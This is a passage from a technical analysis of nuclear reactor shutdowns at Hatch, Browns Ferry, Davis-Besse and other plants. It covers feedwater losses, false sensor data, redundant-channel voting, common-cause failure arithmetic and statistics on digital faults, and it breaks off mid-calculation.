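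Hatch 2 had lost its feedwater in this way twice in 1988, with no software involved. In May the reactor was at 98 per cent power while operators prepared a condensate pump for service. According to an NRC analysis, they released an air bubble into the condensate system as they filled and vented the pump. The bubble tripped the booster pumps and the feed pumps, and the reactor scrammed on falling water level. In its report to the NRC, the plant attributed the event to the operating procedure, which had no instructions for doing this job with the unit on line.

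The second case, in August 1988, is closer to the events of 2008 because it began in the controls. A single in-line fuse protected a circuit that served twelve instruments, including four controllers for the condensate and feedwater systems. When the fuse failed, the booster pumps lost their water supply and tripped, and so did the feed pumps. The plant's owner described this to the NRC as a design deficiency, replaced the fuse, and began reviewing the feedwater controls for similar weaknesses.

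These precedents support the general sequence, in which a small fault causes a real loss of feedwater and then a scram on low water level. They cannot identify the equipment that failed in 2008, because the owner may have changed much of it in the intervening twenty years. The precedents also show why spare pumps offer limited protection. All the pumps in a set draw on the same water supply, and in August 1988 several controllers depended on the same fuse. Shared data can lead to the same kind of common-cause failure if the controllers for several valves or pumps read it.

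### The unstable injection flow

The oscillation in the high-pressure injection flow at Hatch 2 died away once operators switched the system to manual control. In automatic operation, a controller compares the measured flow with the desired flow and changes the turbine's speed to reduce the difference. If the turbine responds late or a valve sticks, the controller keeps correcting after the flow has reached its target, so the flow overshoots first one way and then the other. Manual control removes these repeated corrections.

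The response to manual control suggests that the fault was somewhere in the automatic speed and flow control, and that the pump itself could still deliver water. However, operators had to intervene while already dealing with the loss of feedwater. The system has only one pump train, so if it had failed completely, they would have had to rely on the much smaller isolation cooling pump or reduce the pressure in the vessel so that low-pressure emergency pumps could refill it.

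Hatch's losses of feedwater in 1988 and 2008 each revealed a fault in a backup system. In May 1988, the smaller system started as designed but did not speed up, because a limit switch on one of its valves had failed. NRC analysts included that event in their study of accident precursors, which are events that could lead to fuel damage if further equipment failed.

The NRC also recorded a violation involving the injection system's turbine controls, dated 7 March 2008, the day of the scram. According to the NRC's *Hatch 2 3Q/2008 Plant Inspection Findings* (2008), water had got into the system's lubricating oil twice. Staff had not removed all of it, and the remaining water had corroded the turbine controls. Corroded parts can stick, which could well make the flow oscillate. The scram may therefore have exposed the corrosion, but this is only an inference.

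The finding itself makes this unlikely. Inspectors objected that unplanned repairs to the pump had left the system unavailable, but on 7 March the system started automatically and injected water. The repairs must therefore have taken place at another time. The inspectors also did not mention the scram or the oscillation in their summary.

The numbering of the plant's internal problem reports suggests that the corrosion came to light about two months earlier. Staff had logged it as number 154 in the 2008 series. Another finding in the same NRC list, dated 30 March, has the number 2,274. If staff opened reports in order and at a steady rate, they logged at least

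2,274 / 90 ≈ 25 reports per day

during the first 90 days of the year. They would then have reached number 154 by about 6 January. The steady rate is an assumption, but the real rate would have had to be wildly uneven to put number 154 in March.

The date on the finding is probably the last day of an inspection. The NRC dated its findings from two routine quarterly inspections at the end of each quarter, 31 December and 30 March. It also sent inspectors to Hatch in early March for a supplemental inspection. According to an NRC press release, they came to check what the plant had done after unit 2's performance indicator for high-pressure injection slipped from green to white, the next level of concern, in the second quarter of 2007. The NRC catalogue's entries for inspection report 2008-006, the source of the corrosion finding, include several errors in how staff had identified and evaluated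 problems. A supplemental inspection of this kind would naturally produce such entries.

This evidence makes it very likely that the finding was unrelated to the scram. The corrosion could still have contributed to the oscillation if the earlier repair was incomplete, but the NRC did not make that connection. Inspectors rated the violation as having very low safety significance.

### The outage and the removal of the connections

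The shutdown lasted 48 hours, according to Krebs. Joe Weiss, a control systems consultant, told him that an unplanned shutdown costs a utility about $1 million a day in replacement electricity, which would put the cost of this one at roughly $2 million. That figure isn't directly comparable to the $600,000 estimate for the two-day outage at Browns Ferry, which was for lost revenue.

NRC inspectors published no finding about the software update in their list for the third quarter of 2008. The only finding they listed under events that upset the plant was from the end of 2007. Staff had made two test leads badly, and when the leads failed, one of unit 2's recirculation pumps slowed abruptly. The reactor's power fell, but it did not shut down. The lack of a published finding on the update is weak evidence that the NRC had no criticism of the company, because the agency withheld some findings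 on plant security to avoid helping attackers. A finding about a link between office and control networks could fall into that category.

Later lists of cyber incidents include the event. Beyond Nuclear's *Chatham House* (2015) summarises a study by the London research institute of that name, which listed Hatch with Browns Ferry and Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked Iranian nuclear facilities. Weiss uses "cyber" for accidents as well as attacks, and he told Krebs that most such events in control systems are unintentional. The label is correct in that sense, but it can mislead readers into assuming that someone broke into the plant's computers. Weiss also warned that an event that can happen by accident can probably be caused deliberately, with worse results.

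After the scram, plant engineers physically removed all network connections between the affected servers. They could have corrected the synchronization settings instead, but a later update might have restored the old behaviour. Without a connection, software on the office computer cannot reset the control system, even if the engineer installing it doesn't know the risk. Staff would have to get their chemical data some other way. Removing the connections did not protect against faults inside the control network, such as a failed switch. In Control Global's *When digital communications became safety critical*, Weiss attributed trouble before a scram at Hatch 1 in April 2026 to such a failure.

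## False and missing data inside the protection channels

At Browns Ferry 3 in 2006 and Hatch 2 in 2008, the protection system received accurate readings of abnormal plant conditions. In other shutdowns, the plant was normal but the protection system's own data were wrong. The main question in those cases is how the bad data got past the vote among redundant channels.

### A power limit that moves with the flow

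TVA restarted Browns Ferry 1 in May 2007, 22 years after shutting it down. The restart project took five years and cost $1.8 billion, according to Associated Press' *Browns Ferry Reactor Downgraded Due To Shutdowns* (2008). On 11 August the reactor was at full power when a maintenance technician working nearby noticed a leak from a fitting on a sensing line, a thin pipe that carries pressure from the recirculation system to a flow transmitter. According to NRC inspectors, the fitting came apart while staff were inspecting it. The transmitter then falsely indicated low flow, and the reactor scrammed.

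The power had not changed. It crossed a limit because the limit came down to meet it.

Boiling-water reactors have a limit of this kind because a power level that is safe at full flow may be unsafe at low flow. A single fixed limit would be either too loose at low flow or too tight for normal operation. Designers therefore let the limit rise and fall with the measured flow. A typical form is

limit = 0.66 × W + 66,

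where W is the recirculation flow as a percentage of its rated value, and the limit is a percentage of full power with a cap at 120. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose W is the average of two loops, and the reactor is running at 100 per cent power with both loops really at full flow.

| Indicated flow, loop A | Indicated flow, loop B | W | Power limit | Result at 100% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
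| 100% | 100% | 100% | 120% (capped) | Keeps running |
| 100% | 50% | 75% | 115.5% | Keeps running |
| 100% | 10% | 55% | 102.3% | Keeps running |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 99% | Scram |

In this example, the reactor keeps running despite a modest error in the flow signal, or even a 90 per cent error in one loop. Losing one loop's signal altogether lowers the limit to just below full power. Something similar happened at Browns Ferry 1, where the flow input from one loop failed low.

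The protection system at Browns Ferry compares the limit with "simulated thermal power", which is the neutron signal smoothed by a filter over several seconds so that it follows the heat reaching the water rather than brief spikes. The filter did not help on 11 August because the power signal was steady and correct.

A real loss of flow would also have reduced power. After both pumps stopped at Browns Ferry 3, power fell to about 40 per cent, well below the 66 per cent that the formula above allows with no recirculation flow. This may be why operators had to scram that reactor by hand. The false reading at unit 1 indicated low flow while power was undiminished, a combination the reactor could hardly have produced for more than a moment.

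NRC inspectors traced the scram to one transmitter but did not explain how it satisfied the voting logic. The broken line probably served flow transmitters in several channels, so that one leak lowered the limit in all of them, but this is an inference.

The reactor scrammed at 17:51, according to the operators' telephone report in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for August 13, 2007* (2007). All the control rods went in. The water level fell to 33 inches below instrument zero, which isolated several systems as expected, and the ordinary feedwater pumps restored the level without emergency injection. A flow limiter on the sensing line restricted the leak, and staff closed the line off locally.

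In the same call, the operators listed the scram as a valid actuation of the protection system. By the NRC's definition it probably was not, since the actual flow and power did not meet the conditions for a scram. The isolations that followed were valid, because the water level really had dropped. A search of the telephone reports for invalid actuations would miss even this false trip, because the operators had labeled it valid.

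### The leak and the other four scrams

Staff had known about the leak for six weeks. They logged it on 28 June as routine maintenance, a category that allowed more than twelve weeks for the repair. NRC inspectors concluded that staff had apparently not realised what could happen if the fitting failed.

By then, badly installed compression fittings had already contributed to two scrams. These fittings squeeze a metal ring around a tube to join it to an instrument, and a badly tightened one can hold for a while before it leaks or slips. Unit 1 scrammed five times in its first five months.

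| Date in 2007 | What led to the scram | Underlying fault |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Hydraulic fluid leaked from the turbine controls | Badly installed compression fitting |
| 9 June | False high water level in a moisture separator tripped the turbine | Leaking compression fitting on an instrument line, and oversized drain valves |
| 11 August | False low recirculation flow lowered the power limit | Badly installed compression fitting |
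| 3 September | Hydraulic fluid leaked from the turbine controls | Missing wooden block let a tube rub against steel |
| 12 October | False high water level in a moisture separator tripped the turbine | Failed level transmitter, and oversized drain valves |

False readings were involved in three of the five shutdowns, but only the August reading was inside the neutron monitoring system. The June and October readings were of the water level in a moisture separator, which removes water from the steam between stages of the turbine. If the level gets too high, the turbine trips because water could reach its blades. Both readings were false, but the turbine trips they caused were real, and a reactor at full power cannot keep running after it suddenly loses the turbine. The reactor's protection system therefore responded to a true signal.

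TVA looked for similar faults after the first two scrams. After the May scram, it inspected the fittings on the turbine's hydraulic lines. After the June scram, according to an NRC list of findings, staff checked and tightened the compression fittings on the control panels for the feedwater heaters, moisture separators and main steam. Neither search covered the leaking flow fitting, which belonged to the recirculation system. TVA had limited each search to the system that had failed, but the common factor was how workers had installed the fittings.

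The October scram also had a warning, thirteen weeks earlier. On 12 July staff logged an upward drift in a moisture separator transmitter's level reading and again gave it routine priority. TVA had identified the oversized drain valves after the June event but had not yet dealt with them. After the October scram, it modified the valve stems to limit how far the valves could open. Unit 1 took a week to return to full power.

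The importance of a small leak or a slow drift depends on what the instrument is connected to. A leak that is harmless on one line can scram the reactor on another, so staff who judge these faults by size can easily postpone repairing one that could cause a shutdown.

NRC inspectors rated the delayed repair of the flow fitting as a violation of very low safety significance because the delay had not made any safety equipment unavailable. The agency took the five scrams together more seriously and gave unit 1 a "degraded" rating in February 2008, which brought closer oversight. A spokesman told the Associated Press, however, that the problem was not considered a major safety violation.

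### Errors in the other direction

The leak at Browns Ferry 1 could have had the opposite effect. A flow transmitter of this type measures the difference between the pressures on either side of a device in the pipe, and a larger difference means more flow. A leak in the line on the high-pressure side reduces the difference and lowers the indicated flow, while a leak on the low-pressure side raises it. At full flow the trip limit is already at its cap, so a falsely high flow reading would not change the limit shown to operators. The error would matter only if the real flow fell while the indicated flow stayed high. With a true flow of 50 per cent and an indicated flow of 80, the formula above gives a limit of 118.8 per cent instead of the correct 99.

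Unit 1 had a fault of this sort in 1982. A TVA report in the NRC's records describes flow instruments that left one of the reactor's two trip systems with a scram limit on the unsafe side. The fault also blocked control rod withdrawal, which made the fault visible.

On 7 August 2007, four days before the false low-flow scram, TVA found a less visible error from the restart. Workers had connected the two sensing lines of a steam-flow instrument the wrong way round. The instrument was supposed to detect a break in the steam pipe to one of the emergency cooling pumps and close the valves that isolate that pipe. With the lines reversed, a surge of steam would have pushed the reading down, away from the setpoint. NRC inspectors found that the operators had missed a clue in May, when another instrument on the same lines read below its scale during a test. Staff wrote a work order but did not give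 it enough priority.

The other error was in a conversion from pressure to power. The reactor need not scram when the turbine trips at low power, so the plant bypasses that scram below 30 per cent. Reactor power is estimated for this purpose from the steam pressure at the turbine's first stage. TVA had modified the turbine and then miscalculated how the pressure related to power. During startup on 3 June, the bypass was still in effect when the reactor passed 30 per cent. According to the NRC, the scram on turbine trip was unavailable between about 30 and 34 per cent power, but a separate scram on high reactor pressure still covered a turbine trip.

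In this case, the protection system would have calculated the plant's condition incorrectly even if every sensor had been accurate. More sensors of the same kind would not have helped, because their readings would have gone through the same faulty calculation.

A false trip is obvious within seconds, but an error that would prevent a scram stays hidden until someone tests the instrument, notices an odd reading or needs the protection. Scram records are therefore a poor measure of how many such errors a plant has, and owners have to look for them separately.

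### One sensing line and two votes at Hatch 2

The false trip at Hatch 2 happened on 28 March 1990, eighteen years before the software update that cut off the feedwater. The voting in this event is better documented than in the Browns Ferry 1 scram. Georgia Power, the owner, reported the event to the NRC in *Inadequate Procedure Causes Reactor Scram and Group II Isolation* (1990).

That morning a technician calibrated a pressure transmitter while the reactor was at full power. The transmitter belonged to a system for controlling leakage past the main steam valves after an accident, and had no role in scramming the reactor. At about 08:15 the technician opened the valve that reconnected it to its sensing line. The transmitter was at roughly zero pressure and the line was at reactor pressure, normally about 985 pounds per square inch, so the sudden connection sent a disturbance along the line.

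Two of the reactor's water-level transmitters shared a line. Both readings dropped sharply to a low level, although the real water level was normal.

A level transmitter is easy to upset in this way because it infers the level from a small difference between two large pressures. The normal level at Hatch was about 36 inches above instrument zero, and the scram setpoint at that time was about 12 inches, somewhat higher than in the later events. The pressure of 24 inches of cold water is

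24 × 0.036 ≈ 0.9 pounds per square inch.

A disturbance of less than 0.1% of the line pressure could therefore look like a dangerous fall in level. Connecting an empty transmitter to a line at 985 psi could easily cause such a disturbance.

Hatch had four level channels in two halves of the trip logic, with A1 and A2 in one half and B1 and B2 in the other. The reactor scrammed if at least one channel in each half tripped, an arrangement called one-out-of-two taken twice. A single bad channel could trip only its own half, but the two disturbed transmitters fed A2 and B2, one in each half, so together they met the condition for a scram. Each channel also sealed in, meaning it stayed tripped after its signal recovered, so the two false readings did not have to coincide exactly.

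The shared line feeds a channel in each half of the logic, so a disturbance in it can trip both halves. Connecting it to A1 and A2 instead would have limited a false trip to one half, but that arrangement is dangerous if the line fails in a way that keeps those channels from tripping when they should.

| Channels on the shared line | The line gives a false low level | The line gives a false normal level when the real level is low |
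|---|---|---|
| A2 and B2, as at Hatch | False trip | A1 and B1 can still scram the reactor |
| A1 and A2 | Half the logic trips, and the reactor keeps running | Half A never trips, so there is no scram on low level |

The wiring at Hatch preserves the scram after the loss of any one line, but it also allows one line to cause a false trip. Protecting against both failures requires separate lines for the channels, which means more pipes and more penetrations through the containment wall. Changing the vote to any two of four would not have prevented the false trip, because two false votes were enough to cause it.

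About six seconds after the false signal, all four channels tripped on a real low water level. The level normally drops after a scram, and this time it fell to about 23 inches below instrument zero, which was still 11.8 feet above the fuel and not low enough to start the emergency pumps. The feedwater pumps restored the normal level within about forty minutes.

Someone who knew only that the level was low and that all four channels tripped could easily infer a genuine loss of water when reconstructing such an event. The order of events, timed to the second, shows that two channels tripped before the level changed.

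Georgia Power blamed the calibration procedure, which did not list the pressure transmitter among the instruments that shared a line with the protection system. The technician therefore had no instruction to bring the transmitter up to reactor pressure before opening the valve. The procedure also lacked the extra steps used for other shared instruments, such as temporarily disconnecting a wire so that a disturbance could not trip both channels. The company said it would correct the procedure and review three similar ones at the two units.

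Nearly the same thing had happened at Hatch unit 1 in 1988. Technicians refilling the reference column of another pressure transmitter disturbed level transmitters C and D, which fed A2 and B2, and the reactor scrammed. Georgia Power wrote that the remedies from 1988 could not have prevented the 1990 scram, because staff error caused the first scram and an inadequate procedure caused the second.

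This is correct but incomplete, because in both events one pipe fed two channels in opposite halves of the logic. The 1990 remedies again left that arrangement in place and relied on careful maintenance. That may have been reasonable, since rerouting pipes in an operating plant is expensive and brings its own risks, but another unlisted instrument or hurried technician could still cause a third event. Disconnecting a trip during maintenance also carries a risk, because the reactor temporarily has fewer channels that can act on a real fall in level.

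### The arithmetic of voting and common-cause failure

Voting is very good at rejecting false signals that arise independently. Suppose a reactor has three channels, any two of which can scram it. Each channel produces false trip signals at a rate of λ per year, and each signal lasts for a time τ until staff repair the channel.

New false signals begin at a total rate of 3λ. Each one scrams the reactor only if one of the other two channels is already giving a false signal. Each of those channels spends about λτ of its time in that state, so the chance is about 2λτ. The rate of false scrams is therefore

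3λ × 2λτ = 6λ²τ.

With λ = 0.1 per year, or one false signal per channel every ten years, and a repair time of 8 hours, τ is 8 / 8,760 = 0.00091 years. The result is

6 × 0.1² × 0.00091 ≈ 0.000055 per year,

or about one false scram in 18,000 years. A reactor with a single channel and no vote would have one every ten years.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the false signals have a common cause that affects all the channels at once, such as a shared pipe, power supply or software error. These events occur at a rate of

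0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 per year,

or once in 200 years. The vote does nothing to stop them. They are about 90 times as frequent as the false scrams from independent faults, even though 95 per cent of all false signals are independent.

Other voting rules change the small number but not the large one. The table uses the same assumptions and, for simplicity, treats a common cause as affecting every channel.

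| Voting rule | Independent false scrams | Per year | Per year with common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 2 of 3 | 6λ²τ | 0.000055 | 0.0051 |
| One of two, taken twice | 8λ²τ | 0.000073 | 0.0051 |
| Any 2 of 4 | 12λ²τ | 0.00011 | 0.0051 |
| Any 3 of 4 | 12λ³τ² | 0.00000001 | 0.0050 |

Requiring three votes out of four almost eliminates independent false scrams but barely affects the total. It also makes missed trips more likely. If each channel has a 1 per cent chance of failing when needed, a two-out-of-four rule fails about 4 times in a million demands, and a three-out-of-four rule fails about 600 times in a million.

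In the first example, common-cause faults produce more spurious shutdowns than independent faults once they account for more than 6λτ of all false signals, which is 0.055 per cent, or about one in 1,800. An owner would need to know that common-cause faults are rarer than this before relying on the 18,000-year figure, and no plant is likely to have a long enough record of false signals to show it.

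Faster repair reduces only the false scrams caused by independent faults. If staff left a false signal in place for 30 days, independent faults would cause about 0.0049 false scrams a year, roughly as many as the common causes. Cutting the repair time to 8 hours is therefore very worthwhile. Going from 8 hours to 4 would prevent only another 0.000027 false scrams a year, and an owner would do better to separate two sensing lines.

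The 5 per cent is an assumption, and a more basic weakness is that the model treats faults as arriving at random at a steady rate. Both Hatch events happened because someone was working on an instrument. At the model's rate of 0.005 a year per reactor, two reactors would be expected to have 0.02 common-cause false scrams in two years, and Hatch had two. Hatch was chosen as an example because it had such events, so this does not give a general rate. It does suggest that the risk depends on how often technicians open valves on shared lines at power, which a sensor reliability figure leaves out.

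### Tripping, holding or dropping a channel

A protection system must also handle a channel that has no usable data because a sensor has failed or a cable has broken. The channel can vote for a scram, continue with the last good value, or drop out of the vote.

The choice matters most for computers that combine many readings. The protection system for the pressurised-water reactors at Palo Verde, in Arizona, includes core protection calculators. These estimate how close the fuel is to departure from nucleate boiling, the point at which steam blankets a fuel rod and the rod can no longer shed its heat properly. The calculators require several inputs, including the speed of the coolant pumps.

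In June 2004 an electrical fault about 47 miles away caused Palo Verde to lose its outside power supply. The coolant pumps slowed, and the calculators tripped units 1 and 2 from full power because the estimated margin was too small. Browns Ferry 1 also scrammed at full power on a reduced flow signal, but at Palo Verde the pumps had actually slowed.

A calculator that had lost its pump-speed signal shortly before and kept using the last good value would have calculated the margin as though the pumps were still at full speed. The software reportedly had a similar fault in about 2005 and held a failed sensor's last good value when it should have tripped the channel. Neither that fault nor any resulting shutdown has been confirmed. The October 2005 shutdown of Palo Verde 2 and 3, recorded in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 12, 2005* (2005), was a separate matter that concerned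 emergency core cooling.

An invented example is enough to compare the three responses. A reactor has four channels, any two of which can scram it, and one channel loses its data. As before, each healthy channel has a 1 per cent chance of failing on demand and gives 0.1 false signals a year. All faults are independent.

| Response of the affected channel | Votes then needed from the other three | Chance of missing a real condition | False scrams per year while the fault lasts |
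|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | One | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3 |
| Hold a normal value | Two | 3 in 10,000 | 0.000055 |
| Drop out | Two | 3 in 10,000 | 0.000055 |

Tripping the channel gives the most protection in a real emergency, because a trip signal from just one more channel will scram the reactor. But a false signal in any of the other three channels will also cause a scram. The chance of this is about 1 in 3,700 over an 8-hour repair and about 1 in 40 over 30 days.

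Holding and dropping have the same results in the table, but a dropped channel is easier to detect. When a channel drops out, the system can raise an alarm, and the licence can set a time limit for the repair. A channel with a frozen value may appear healthy until the next test, perhaps months later. If a second channel freezes in the meantime, both remaining channels must work, and the chance of missing a real condition rises to about 2 per cent. If a third freezes, that measurement can no longer scram the reactor.

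A held value can also cause a false trip if plant conditions change. Suppose the flow signal at a boiling-water reactor freezes at 50 per cent during operation at reduced power. By the formula used earlier, the affected channel's power limit will stay at 99 per cent. When operators later raise the flow and return the reactor to full power, that channel will vote for a scram.

A reading that disappears for a fraction of a second may not justify a trip vote. Designers can bridge such a gap by holding the last value for a strictly limited time, then tripping or dropping the channel if the reading has not returned. The limit must be much shorter than the time in which the measured quantity could become dangerous.

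None of these responses would have applied automatically at Browns Ferry 1, since the data did not appear missing. Many industrial transmitters send 4 milliamperes for the bottom of their range and 20 for the top. A broken wire gives zero current, which the receiving equipment can recognise as a fault. A broken pressure line leaves the wire and transmitter working, so the current can stay within the normal range and look like a genuine low flow. Detecting the fault would require comparing the signal with something else, such as the flow in another channel or the reactor's power.

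The three responses differ most when every channel loses its data together. If all four channels trip, the reactor scrams at once, perhaps unnecessarily. If all four hold their last values, the reactor keeps running with no working protection based on that measurement, possibly without anyone knowing. If all four drop out, no channels remain to vote. A system that drops faulty channels must therefore limit how many it drops, for example by dropping only one and counting any further loss as a vote to scram.

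## Other digital faults, and how often they shut plants down

A digital fault can also interrupt operators' monitoring of the reactor without affecting the reactor itself. This happened in 2003, when a computer worm reached the network of a nuclear plant in Ohio.

### A worm disables the displays at Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003 a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, got into the Davis-Besse plant on Lake Erie. The worm, known as Slammer, exploited a flaw in a Microsoft database program. According to the NRC's *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003), each infected server sent 376-byte packets to random addresses, and any vulnerable server that received one began to do the same. The traffic overloaded the network, and the plant's computers could no longer communicate with each other, whereas at Browns Ferry 3 network traffic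 probably overwhelmed the processors of individual controllers.

The computers slowed during the morning. By 16:50 the operators had lost the safety parameter display system, which brings together the readings they would need most in an accident. By 17:13 they had also lost the plant process computer. The display stayed down for 4 hours 50 minutes and the process computer for 6 hours 9 minutes, so the operators had neither for almost four and a half hours.

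The reactor had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel head of its vessel. NRC staff did not consider the event significant, because the plant's control and protection functions still worked. According to OODA Loop (2003), the display also had an analogue backup that the worm did not affect. An NRC spokesman told CBS News that neither computer formally counted as safety equipment.

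The worm would probably not have scrammed a running reactor either, since the protection system did not depend on those two computers. But the operators would have had to work out the plant's condition from separate instruments, which takes longer and makes a second fault easier to miss. A count of spurious shutdowns leaves out faults like this one.

The owner's firewall blocked the type of traffic the worm used, but a consultant who supplied software to the company had a separate line into the corporate network that bypassed the firewall. The worm came down this line from the consultant's infected server and then crossed from the corporate network to the plant's. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. They also did not know about an NRC order of February 2002 that warned of connections bypassing network protection, because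 the company's information technology staff had dealt with the order without telling them. Similarly, at Hatch 2 in 2008, the engineer who rebooted the computer did not know about a risky link that some other staff knew about.

### Shutdowns with a digital cause

First reports of a shutdown often do not establish whether the cause was digital. Browns Ferry 3 scrammed automatically in May 2014 when the reactor's water level fell by about 40 inches after a power interruption. The Times Free Press article mentions no software or network fault, so this event does not belong in the same category as the 2006 shutdown.

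It is unclear whether a digital fault led to the scram at Hatch 1 on 26 February 2026. Operators scrammed the reactor by hand at 1 per cent power because equipment outside the reactor systems was "not responding as expected", according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 27, 2026* (2026). That wording could describe a software fault, a stuck valve or many other things. The same unit's scram in April 2026 had a digital cause if Weiss is right about the failed network switch.

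Better evidence on causes comes from an international database of computer faults at nuclear plants. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Computer-based Systems Important to Safety (COMPSIS) Project* (2012) summarises a study of 40 events from the database. The agency did not name the plants.

At one plant, the automatic voltage regulator, which keeps the generator's voltage steady, had two redundant channels that shared a converter. When the converter failed, the plant lost control of the voltage and eventually scrammed. The agency recommended a separate converter for each channel. Another regulator failed during a repair, when a technician accidentally shone a torch into the end of a fibre-optic cable, which carried signals as light. The stray beam caused the plant to lose its main generator.

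A pushbutton caused another shutdown. When a button is pressed once, its metal contacts can touch and separate several times within a few thousandths of a second. Fast software may count each touch as a new press unless it has a "de-bouncing" routine that ignores the extra ones. For example, if each press should change the desired water level by 1 inch but the software counts four touches, an operator who presses the button five times expects a change of 5 inches and gets 20. At this plant, the programmers had left out the routine, so the operator's command went far beyond the intended level and the plant tripped. Older electromechanical controls were often too slow to respond to such brief contacts.

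At another plant, a control card for steam generator water level failed and drove a feedwater valve fully open. The reactor then scrammed on low water level, although an open valve should raise the level. Plants commonly stop the feedwater when a steam generator overfills, which may explain why the level then fell.

In these cases, apart perhaps from the torch accident, a control fault disturbed the plant and a trip followed. Two other shutdowns happened without such a disturbance. In one, staff left the test switches on a digital rod position indicator in the test position after maintenance, and the unit tripped because the indicator was out of service. In the other, the shift manager ordered a trip after misunderstanding an operator's explanation during a discussion of incomplete software checks on a calculator that monitors the control rods. In its operating mode at the time, the plant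 did not need the calculator, so even a software fault would not have required a shutdown.

### The share of trips due to digital faults

The most recent count covers the written reports that US plants sent to the NRC from 2016 to 2023. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, searched 1,580 reports for words such as "software", "microprocessor" and "PLC". They read the 206 that matched and classified 43 as digital events, of which 23 involved hardware and 20 software. They attributed 19 unexpected reactor trips to digital faults, about 5.6 per cent of all unexpected trips in the period.

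The United States had about 95 operating reactors on average in those eight years, or 760 reactor-years. An average reactor would therefore have had one trip from a digital fault in

760 / 19 = 40 years,

which is the length of an original US operating licence.

The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because a keyword search misses reports in which the owner says only that a circuit card failed and staff replaced it. John Sieber, a member of the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, complained at a 2009 meeting that he could not tell from such reports what had gone wrong.

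The share of reported digital faults that tripped the reactor, 19 of 43, overstates the share for all digital faults, because a fault in a turbine or feedwater controller often becomes reportable only when it causes a trip. Liu and colleagues also examined a broader industry database, with 636 probable digital failures from 1997 to 2023. More than half were in radiation monitors or plant process computers, which mostly inform operators and do not run equipment. Digital turbine controls accounted for only 7 of the 636, although they were among the systems most often involved in the reports to the NRC. Most digital faults, like the one at Davis-Besse, take away information and leave the reactor running.

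The share of NRC reports that involved digital faults rose from 1.37 per cent in 2016 to 5.56 per cent in 2023. There were only about five events a year on average, so a few more or fewer change the share considerably. The share also rises if plants install more digital equipment or file fewer reports on other subjects, so the increase does not by itself show that reliability worsened. Liu and colleagues lacked consistent figures for the number of digital devices in service and their hours of operation, and concluded that the data could not yet support routine estimates of failure rates.

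*Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* (2012), an earlier study for Idaho National Laboratory, included trips from both analogue and digital equipment. From 383 US reactor trips between January 2007 and July 2012, Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues selected 96 that a better system or process might have prevented. In each, work on a control system caused the trip, operators took manual control and could not keep the plant steady, or an automatic system failed while enough equipment remained to keep the reactor running.

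| Origin of the trip | Trips |
|---|---|
| Feedwater control system | 26 |
| Turbines that drive the feedwater pumps | 11 |
| Feedwater regulating valves | 10 |
| Feedwater pumps | 7 |
| Condensate system | 7 |
| Reactor protection system | 16 |
| All other systems | 22 |

The column adds up to 99 because three trips had two causes. Without the double counting, the supply of water accounts for 59 of the 96 trips, or 61 per cent. Feedwater control alone accounts for 26 of the 96 trips that Quinn and colleagues selected as avoidable, or 27 per cent, but only about 7 per cent of all 383 trips.

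An electronic component failed in 22 of the 26 feedwater control trips. Quinn and colleagues did not separate digital components from analogue ones, so this figure is not evidence about digital equipment in particular. Their data do show that faults which cut off or disturb the water supply, like the one at Hatch 2 in 2008, caused many more avoidable trips than faults in the protection system did.

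Fifteen of the 16 protection system trips happened during testing or maintenance. In 2009, technicians at Braidwood 2, in Illinois, had put one of four channels in the tripped state for a test. A momentary spike then tripped a second channel, which was enough to scram the reactor. Investigators found no human error, equipment failure or plant activity that could have caused the spike.

The fault at Dresden 3, also in Illinois, was in a monitor designed to detect dangerous power oscillations. In 2010 operators were switching the protection system to a different power supply when the monitor lost power and tripped half of the logic. Switching the supply had presumably tripped the other half. Staff found a blown fuse in the monitor, replaced it and ran the equipment for 72 hours without finding any other defect. Later analysis showed that electrical noise could trigger a circuit that blows the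 fuse to protect the monitor's electronics. Staff had not identified the source of the noise when they reported the event.

The remaining protection system trip appears to be one at Brunswick 1, in North Carolina. A delayed signal from the feed pumps allowed the water level to drop, and the reactor scrammed because the level really was low. Quinn and colleagues nevertheless listed it among the spurious protection system actuations.

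### How often digital faults have a common cause

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electric utilities, reviewed 322 digital events at US plants to see how often one fault disables several redundant parts, known as a common-cause failure. EPRI's chief nuclear officer told the NRC that software did not stand out as a dominant cause of these failures (Larsen, 2009, *Digital Instrumentation & Controls Briefing and Electric Power Research Institute Report*). In 49 events involving safety-related systems, EPRI found no actual common-cause failure of a whole system and six potential ones. A software design error caused only one of the six.

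A sample of 49 is too small to show that such failures are very rare. If 6 per cent of safety-system events were common-cause failures of a whole system, the chance of finding none in 49 would be

0.94⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05,

or about one in twenty. At 5 per cent, the share assumed in the earlier voting example, the chance would be about one in twelve. The 49 events also leave out most of EPRI's collection, including the non-safety controls that are more likely to disturb a plant. Liu and colleagues noted that in EPRI's studies those non-safety systems had more design-related weaknesses in both hardware and software.

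Other reviews found a higher share of common-cause events. Bickel's *Risk implications of digital reactor protection system operating experience* (2008) examined the first generation of digital protection systems at seven US plants. Liu and colleagues also cite a Brookhaven National Laboratory search of US reports from 2005 to 2015.

| Review | Digital events | Common-cause events | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
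| Bickel, protection systems, 1984–2006 | 141 | 26 | 18% |
| Brookhaven, US reports, 2005–2015 | 97 | 18 potential or confirmed | 19% |
| Nuclear Energy Agency, several countries, to 2011 | 82 | 16 | 20% |
| Larsen, on EPRI's safety-related events | 49 | 6 potential, none actual | 12% |

The first three figures are surprisingly close, but they do not mean that a fifth of all digital faults have a common cause. The reviewers used different definitions, and some US events may appear in more than one collection. There is also a strong reporting bias. The Nuclear Energy Agency pointed out that a plant may not report the failure of one processor in a redundant system, because the system still works.

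The bias can be large. Suppose plants have 1,000 digital faults, of which 50 have a common cause. They report all 50, but only a fifth of the other 950, or 190. The database then contains 240 events, and the apparent share of common-cause faults is

50 / 240 ≈ 21 per cent,

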